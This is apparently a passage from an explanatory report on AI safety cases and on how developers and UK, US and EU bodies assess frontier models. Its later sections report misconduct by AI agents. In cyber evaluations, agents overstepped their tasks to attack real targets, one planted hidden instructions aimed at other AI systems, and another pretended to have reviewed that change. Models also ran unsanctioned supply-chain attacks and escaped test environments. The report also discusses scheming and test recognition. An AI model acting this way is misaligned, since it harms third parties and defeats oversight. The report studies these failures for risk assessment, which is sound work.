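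The true figure reaches this minimum of 75% only if no two of the sub-claims could be false at once. It reaches its maximum of 95% if they would all be false for the same reason. Shared causes therefore help here, whereas they hurt DeepMind's scheming argument, in which either of two inabilities was enough. (Barrett and colleagues describe the second formula as assuming independence, but it holds without that assumption.)

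In their seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues gave the three smaller claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% based on the evidence, and allowed for some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying all the probabilities gave about 20% for the seven-day claim. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To be 95% confident in this small fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. By the same arithmetic, a case with 50 parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each.

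A second argument can raise confidence in the verdict. If two independent arguments each give 77% confidence and either is enough to support the verdict, the chance that at least one holds is about 95%. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether developers can find arguments that are independent enough to do this for the worst harms.

The inputs are also shaky. To estimate how likely some defeaters were to hold up, Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a panel of experts. The panel gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have reasons not to shut a product down, and 19% to the objection that models could scheme their way past fine-tuning. Ten repeats produced similar answers, so the procedure is reproducible. But copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

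Bloomfield and Rushby, who set out the method, advise using the final percentages only to compare arguments or find weak spots. In one set of interviews, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of calculating confidence and only one had a positive view.

A confidence of 77% in a safety case doesn't mean a 23% chance of disaster, because the system may turn out to be harmless even if the argument is wrong. Let *c* be the confidence in the argument, *r*₁ the risk if it is sound and *r*₂ the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is then:

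c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂

Suppose the argument is meant to show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and suppose the chance is 2% if the argument is wrong. With 77% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about 0.54%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the developer might do more good by limiting the damage in that event, for example by giving fewer people access, than by refining the 0.1% estimate.

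### Hazard analysis

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, have a more basic objection. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if the AI cases also use those industries' methods, and they think most so far have adopted the name without doing enough of the underlying work.

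Hazard analysis starts early in a system's design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers list the possible sources of harm, remove those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The safety case records these decisions and bases its argument on them.

By contrast, much of the AI work that Feakins and colleagues surveyed starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They compare this with aviation, where engineers test engines against bird strikes but consider the aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test. They also criticise the cyber template for attaching evidence directly to its claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument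 in between. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example is an attempt to supply that argument.

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, whose top goal is that a frontier system doesn't lead to a catastrophe. It examines two hazardous events. The first is the model providing dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the case lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

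For weapons, the analysis starts with the training data, which is too large for a developer to remove every dangerous fact. The developer therefore can't eliminate the hazard, but it can reduce the risk by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. Since that method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then has to accept the remaining risk or ask for further reductions.

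This sketch shows the order of work well, but it would not be enough for a verdict. Feakins and colleagues don't estimate how much each step reduces the risk. The remaining problem they suggest the owner might accept is a side effect of the safeguard, since training on ratings makes models more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter users. The owner also needs to know how likely the model still is to help someone build a weapon, and would need tests and risk estimates like those the AI researchers have been working on to find out.

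The criticism is strongest on timing. A developer that starts the analysis before training can leave dangerous material out of the data or choose a different design. Once the model is finished, the developer has already paid for it and can only add safeguards or decide not to release it. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 at least move some of the argument earlier.

### The Nimrod safety case

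An RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The original manufacturer had recently written a safety case for the aircraft, which Haddon-Cave examined in his official review of the accident. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

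The Nimrod safety case did not deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the same passage, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

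He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their authors argued that equipment was safe instead of asking why it might not be, so they tended to reach the conclusion they had started with. Auditors paid more attention to whether the authors had followed the process than to whether the argument was good.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. He also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them. But other regulators took up the criticisms, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors has an appendix on them.

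AI companies already write their own safety cases, so bringing the work in-house would not solve the problem for them. The Nimrod's crews had a strong reason to find its faults because they flew in it. An AI company's staff may know their model as well as the crews knew the aircraft, but they also gain from its release, and most of the people harmed by a catastrophic misuse would be outside the company.

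Defenders of safety cases reply that writing out an argument exposes its hidden assumptions. Clymer, who co-wrote two of the main papers on AI safety cases, expects them to help mostly by making researchers think more clearly. Working on safety cases led him to worry about rare failures that tests miss. In one of his examples, one copy of a model turns against people and then persuades the other copies to do the same. The seven-day example supports this reply on a small scale, since few people would have asked about delays between the stages if the notation hadn't required a side-claim. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

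Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the effect on researchers is more likely to be bad. Feakins and colleagues report his view that companies should focus on collecting evidence, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will start looking for reasons to believe it. There isn't much data to settle the dispute. Sujan et al. (2016) describe safety cases as accepted practice in several industries, but cite studies that found a lack of evidence that they work as a regulatory tool.

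Both effects are probably real, and which is stronger depends a good deal on the reader. Stating an assumption explicitly helps a critic who wants to attack it. If the only readers are colleagues who want the release to go ahead, a longer document may just make them more confident, as it did with the Nimrod.

### Whether strong cases will come in time

Greenblatt also doubts that companies could write a good enough case for much more powerful AI, even if they tried. For systems that outperform the best human experts at intellectual work, he asks for a case showing that the company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25%. If a company builds such a system within four years, he puts its chance of producing that case at less than 20%.

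One obstacle is that the case would have to show that the model's weights were safe from theft by the most capable states, even in their most determined operations. He doesn't expect any AI company to reach this level of security in that time without severely hampering its own work.

The other is scheming, which Greenblatt thinks is reasonably likely in a model of this kind. He also thinks tests can't shift this judgement far enough. Even with unusually favourable evidence, he imagines lowering his estimate to only about 3%. The company would still need to cut the risk by a factor of 12 to reach 0.25%, perhaps by showing that its safeguards would hold against a scheming model. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't make even a tenfold cut of this sort at a cost it could bear.

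Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop until they can write a safety case. That could take years, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. He often wouldn't want a relatively careful company to stop, because it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from less careful ones. He acknowledges that every company can tell itself it is the careful one.

These percentages are one person's judgement, and they depend on a demanding limit and a short timetable. They don't show that a safety case for a less powerful model, or one about a novice with a jailbreak, is infeasible. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will stop some of its work after an incident. But the longest known pause in training OpenAI's most advanced models lasted days or weeks, which doesn't show whether the company would stop for years.

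If companies are going to build these systems anyway, Greenblatt would rather they published an honest account of the risk than an argument for safety. Such an account is still useful when the risk is high.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now takes roughly this form. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, and its central documents are Risk Reports. Under the policy, the company publishes these with some details removed and aims to have credible outsiders review them.

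Anthropic had done a trial assessment the year before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

The later reports reach their verdict through numbered claims, much as a safety case would. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has these three among them, and the first two also appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February:

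| Claim | Main support | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| There was little reason to expect dangerous misalignment in the first place | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of making research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned | Risk |
| The alignment assessment found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals | Tests before release, and checks that training had not made the tests unreliable | Risk, if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests |
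| The model could not have undermined the assessment | Its limited reliability on complex tasks, and an examination of how realistic the tests were and whether it recognised them as tests | Feasibility |

Only the third claim is about what the model can do, but the second depends heavily on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% probability that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes the assessment 95% of the time. A dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it can't undermine the assessment, and 90% of the time if it can. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1% if a dangerous model couldn't undermine the assessment, but only to 4.7% if it could, which makes the pass almost no evidence of safety.

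The starting probability matters just as much. A reviewer who starts at 20% ends up at 5% after the same pass, even if the model can't fool anyone. Anthropic therefore needs the first claim, which is the one someone like Greenblatt is most likely to dispute. Relying on "experience with earlier models" is also a little like believing the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. But Anthropic does at least state this as a claim and give reasons, so reviewers can argue with it.

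For some models, the rating comes mainly from a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, notes that the company had already rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Small differences can also build up. If a model had five successors, each 30% riskier than the one before, an increase that tests might easily miss, the fifth would be nearly four times as risky as the original.

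In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September also used "low". Nobody can compare such a word with a limit like 0.1% a year unless the company says what range of probabilities the word covers. The change still shows that Anthropic's own assessors had become less confident.

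The August report was also out of date in one respect by the time people read it, because it described the situation on 15 July, nine days before Anthropic released Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but was now quite a long time.

Its most awkward disclosure concerned the classifiers Anthropic uses to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and the platforms handled around 133 million exchanges.

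Any red-team results for the classifiers would be feasibility evidence. As in the Hugging Face incident, such results don't provide protection where the safeguards aren't running. An estimate of the actual risk had to include 50,000 people with unfiltered access, and anyone who assumed that the safeguards covered all users would have left them out. The gap is a defeater for the claim that the safeguards were in place, though it doesn't show that a contractor misused the models. More testing of the classifiers could not have uncovered the gap.

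The disclosure in this Risk Report counts in favour of Risk Reports in general, because it would have had little place in a document written only to show that a model was safe.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's test of whether safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk combines feasibility evidence with a judgement of risk. Red-teaming and containment tests can provide the feasibility evidence by showing how much the safeguards achieve under test conditions. Whether that is sufficient depends on who will use the model, for what, and how much harm the company is prepared to accept.

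In September 2026, OpenAI reached opposite verdicts on two closely related models. It went ahead with GPT-6 Astra despite the model's "Critical" cyber rating, relying on safeguards and limits on access, but shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to shelve the release to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

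The finding about GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence about risk because it concerned how the model behaves with the access it has, not only what it can do. It is also stronger evidence than a clean result would have been, for the same reason that a success in a capability test proves more than a failure. In Assurance 2.0's terms, OpenAI had found a rebutting defeater for the claim that the model does what people authorise it to do, so any argument for release that needed this claim had lost its support.

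The decision leaves the feasibility question open. A model that is too unreliable for public release might still be safe enough for a few trained people to use on an isolated network, where overstepping would do little damage. OpenAI could also train the model not to overstep, but it would then need new tests, because the model might have learned only to pass the old ones.

The shelved release is also some evidence about OpenAI's review process. If a company's reviewers approve every model, an outsider can't tell whether they are careful or just signing the forms. A costly refusal is much more likely from reviewers who can stop a release. The refusal gives less reassurance about the models they approved, because reviewers who are willing to refuse can still miss a danger that none of their tests revealed.

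## How governments assess frontier systems

The developers in the previous section judged their own models. Governments check some of this work, but they ask different questions. Britain's AISI tests what a model can do and how easily people can get past its safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), concentrates on abilities that could threaten national security. The European Commission can require companies to explain why the risks of their models are acceptable, which is closer to asking for a safety case.

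| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI and partner agencies (US) | The Commission's AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Does the model have abilities that threaten national security? | Has the company assessed its risks and kept them acceptable? |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models |
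| Tests | Cyber, other misuse, autonomy, safeguards | Cyber, biology, chemistry, foreign models | Companies do most of the testing, but the Office can do its own |
| Publication | Selected results | Little since it stopped releasing reports in 2026 | Limited news of its inquiries |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Fines, required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### What British testing is for

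According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), AISI said when it began testing that its results would be early warnings of possible harm and would not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". Developers would still decide whether to release their models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI says it thinks the science is "too nascent" for outside evaluations to give confident assurance of safety. Such evaluations can still give a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses, and they give developers a reason to take more care.

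In October 2026, AISI was still not trying to act as a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it doesn't want to impose requirements and hopes to work with developers on good practice that could later become formal standards. A developer can therefore cite AISI's testing as evidence for its own argument, but not as approval.

*AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations* (James, 2024) lists the institute's main methods as automated capability tests, red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of AI agents. AISI uses them to study misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. For cyber capability tests, AISI turns off the developer's classifiers, so the result shows what someone could do with the model after getting past them. Safeguard tests leave the protections on and measure how hard they are to get past. Neither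 result alone shows both how bad a breach would be and how hard it is to achieve.

AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only selected results. It has £66 million a year, and it gets models before release only because developers agree to provide them.

AISI's access to new models looked uncertain in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a September letter in which AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini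 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology should not assume any arrangement is permanent. If AISI has published nothing about a model, the reason may be diplomatic and unrelated to the model's risks.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on longer simulated attacks. The model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, whereas no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

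The longer test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step takeover of a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

The conditions made this easier than many real attacks. AISI describes its simulated networks as small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that there were no active defenders and no security monitoring. The evaluators also told the model to attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's statement that it had "explicitly directed" the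 model and given it network access. The test therefore does not show whether the model would attack anyone on its own initiative.

Three successes in ten attempts also leave the model's true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, since no model had completed that simulation before.

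Small improvements at each step can greatly raise the final score. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model with a 30% chance of completing the attack would have a 96.3% chance of success at each step. Raising that to 98.4% would double its overall chance to 60%. Under the same assumptions, a person who could rescue the model from one failed step would raise its overall chance from 30% to about 67%. The score for unaided attacks may therefore considerably understate what a skilled criminal could do with the model.

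The later version had the same name as the earlier one. AISI warns that its estimates of AI capabilities can change with a new version of an existing model, even when no company releases a new model. A developer who relies on a test result in a safety case should therefore specify exactly which version the evaluators tested, and have a reason to think the result also applies to the version people will use.

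### A network built to be harder

The Mythos Preview result did not establish whether a model could break into a well-protected network. AISI spent five months building one to test this, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has automated protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators. The builders didn't plant a route for the attacker to find.

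Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports test results that AISI published at the start of December. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the research computers but not how to do it. The models carried out experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

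AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or help from a person could improve its performance. But a mistake in the network's router made the task easier than AISI intended. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they didn't have to break into its outer computers first. The results may therefore overstate how well the models would do against a network with these defences set up correctly.

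In AISI's simulation, no security team, human or AI, defended the network, and the models' own safeguards were off. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that most companies accumulate. Some of these missing elements would help an attacker, and others would get in the way. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he considered it a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risks.

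In SaferAI's risk formula, these results mainly help estimate *P*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The cost also affects *A*, the number of attempts, because an attacker with $10,000 could pay for nearly 60 runs at $168 each. The test gives no information about the number of attackers or the damage they would do.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In these two tests, the models attacked because AISI asked them to. In August 2026, however, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, since a real attacker would have it, so they didn't need to escape from anything. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised by the lack of network isolation. He thought attacks on real targets were entirely to be expected when agents had open internet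 access and the developers' cyber classifiers were turned off.

Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an agent submitted a change containing hidden instructions to a software project, to manipulate other AI systems. A second agent then pretended to have reviewed the change. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on so that they bring the attack into their own systems.

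The government's evaluators at AISI paused their riskiest cyber evaluations after running into the same problem as OpenAI in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access and the live monitoring that AISI added before resuming most evaluations around the start of October. AISI also reconsidered the design of the tests.

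On 28 September AISI published a test of what models do in such situations without being asked. The test ran entirely in simulation, using a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's summary is more cautious, stating that unsanctioned attack activity was more frequent in Astra than in previous OpenAI models.

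This is evidence of both a model's propensity (what it tends to do) and its capability (what it can do). A model might be able to carry out such an attack but never do so unless told to, or it might try often and fail. Because AISI counted completed attacks, a higher figure could reflect greater capability, a stronger tendency to overstep, or both.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In its system card, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. When the company simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that models can sometimes recognise a test, which limits how far the results generalise.

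Both findings could be correct, since a model could behave better than its predecessor on most tasks and worse on a few dangerous ones. OpenAI simulated its employees' ordinary work, in which a supply-chain attack may rarely offer any advantage, while AISI studied a situation where models had a reason and an opportunity to attack. Readers of a safety case that included only an average over ordinary work would miss the worse behavior on dangerous tasks, while AISI's figure alone would give them the impression that the model attacks other people's software in nearly a third of its tasks.

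### From 29.2% to an expected number of attacks

To estimate the risk in use, an analyst also needs to know how often the model gets into a situation like AISI's, and how often the safeguards stop it. If the situations in use resemble the simulation closely enough for the same rate to apply, the expected number of attacks a day is:

tasks per day × share of tasks that present such a situation × 0.292 × share of attacks that get past the safeguards

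Suppose people give the model ten million tasks a day. If one task in 100,000 presents such a situation and the safeguards stop 90% of attacks, the formula gives about three attacks a day. If only one task in ten million presents one and the safeguards stop 99%, it gives about one attack a year. The inputs are invented, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000 even though both use the same AISI result. The other inputs have to come from records of how people use the model and how well the safeguards perform.

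The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to use. Astra's rate was about 4.6 times as high. If both models did the same work behind the same safeguards, the expected number of attacks would rise by the same factor. But people may give a more capable model longer tasks and more access, or the developer may give it stronger safeguards.

AISI's finding is much stronger as a defeater (a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case) than as a risk estimate. A single unrequested attack is enough to refute the claim that a model always stays within its task. A developer could reply that the classifiers would have stopped the attack, but its argument would then depend on safeguards.

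### American testing in private

The American center also depends on developers' consent. Leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with it. When the Trump administration removed "safety" from the center's name in June 2025, it told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the center would also study foreign systems and look for hidden vulnerabilities in them.

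In one of its published evaluations, from September 2025, the center concluded that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This finding compares how well the models' safeguards hold, but it doesn't establish that a model that answered 8% was safe enough to release.

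Readers can no longer expect regular reports of this kind. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center's public reports had stopped. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

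The center has also moved closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Without published reports, outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

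Some results still appear through partners. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with the center. It contains 600 questions about chemistry work that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

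Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models to pass. That makes the scores more trustworthy as a measure of what models know and when they refuse. But the scores don't directly measure uplift, because a model's good answer may not help a beginner much in the laboratory, as Hong and colleagues found when they tested novices there.

### A classified threshold

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber ability, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

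A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government may also help choose those partners. According to the text quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The government finalised its framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, didn't publish it.

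The order sets a threshold for capability rather than risk, so who will be able to use a model doesn't affect whether it meets the threshold. Early access could still reduce the risk if the partners use the time to fix the weaknesses that the model finds. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help both attackers and developers who want a better score. But outsiders then can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or how far below it a model falls.

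A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced in Congress on 10 November, would make the reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Before releasing a model, developers would give it to the NSA with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days to examine it, which could be extended by another 30, and the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model without waiting. The deployment plans would let reviewers consider who will use the model and under which safeguards, which a capability test doesn't cover.

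### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which the law calls systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these companies must test their models, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber threats. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and the duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

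The Code's chapter on safety and security begins with risk identification. Signatories must consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also search for others, including threats to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm. Evaluators can't complete this step by testing the model, because they first need to know what to test for.

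In the next step, risk analysis, the company collects information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. It tests the model, using elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could achieve. It then works out how the model could contribute to harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. After release, it has to keep monitoring the model and revise its analysis.

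The estimate of probability and severity is a direct risk evaluation, and a company can't make it from test scores alone. Under the Code, a company may express the estimate as numbers, a grid of likelihood and severity, or a word such as "moderate", which is as hard to compare with a numerical limit as Anthropic's "low".

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It can add other measures, such as propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must explain why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests, future changes and safeguards that work less well than expected. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges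 the risks acceptable.

Suppose a company puts a model in its second-highest cyber tier if the model can take over a hardened network without help. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy would be good evidence that the model belongs in that tier. The company would still have to argue separately that the risk at that tier is acceptable, perhaps because classifiers block most attackers and only vetted customers have full access. It would also need to account for the chance that the classifiers fail more often in use than in tests.

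Companies have considerable freedom in making that judgement. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, and a company can define its tiers purely by capability. A lenient company could therefore set its tiers high, stay below the most serious one and give a thin explanation of why this is enough. The requirement to justify the tiers is meant to prevent this, but its effectiveness depends on how closely the AI Office reads the justification and whether it is willing to reject a bad one.

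### The model report

The company records its reasoning in a model report, which it normally has to give the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the testing and the safeguards. In it, the company also has to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The company has to include reports from any outside evaluators and examples of test inputs and outputs, so that officials can examine more than the scores.

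This covers most of what Buhl and colleagues want in a safety case. The acceptance criteria serve as the objective, the justification as the argument, the test results as evidence, and the foreseeable conditions as the scope. The report must also stay current, like safety cases in the nuclear industry. A signatory must update it if there is reason to think the justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Six months can be a long time in AI, as GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September 2026 and AISI had published results for its successor by early December.

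A company has to publish only a summary of its report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive details. The public may therefore learn that a company considers a risk acceptable without being able to check its argument.

### The Commission's first use of its powers

The duties on companies began to apply in August 2025, though companies had longer to bring models already on the market into compliance. The Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the new powers, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

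In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a recall is the strongest measure in the AI Act, and that the Commission had not mentioned it in connection with particular incidents before. A recall would work best for a model that runs on the company's own computers. If people have already downloaded the weights, withdrawing the model can't remove their copies, so the judgement before release matters much more.

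The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to send companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including how companies use outside evaluators and monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

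A company can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If its documents don't establish whether it is complying, the EU's AI Office can evaluate the model. A developer can't end the inquiry by declining to take part, as it can with AISI.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents but her officials lacked an overall picture. The officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had taken place in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and Virkkunen said companies didn't always know what their agents were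 doing.

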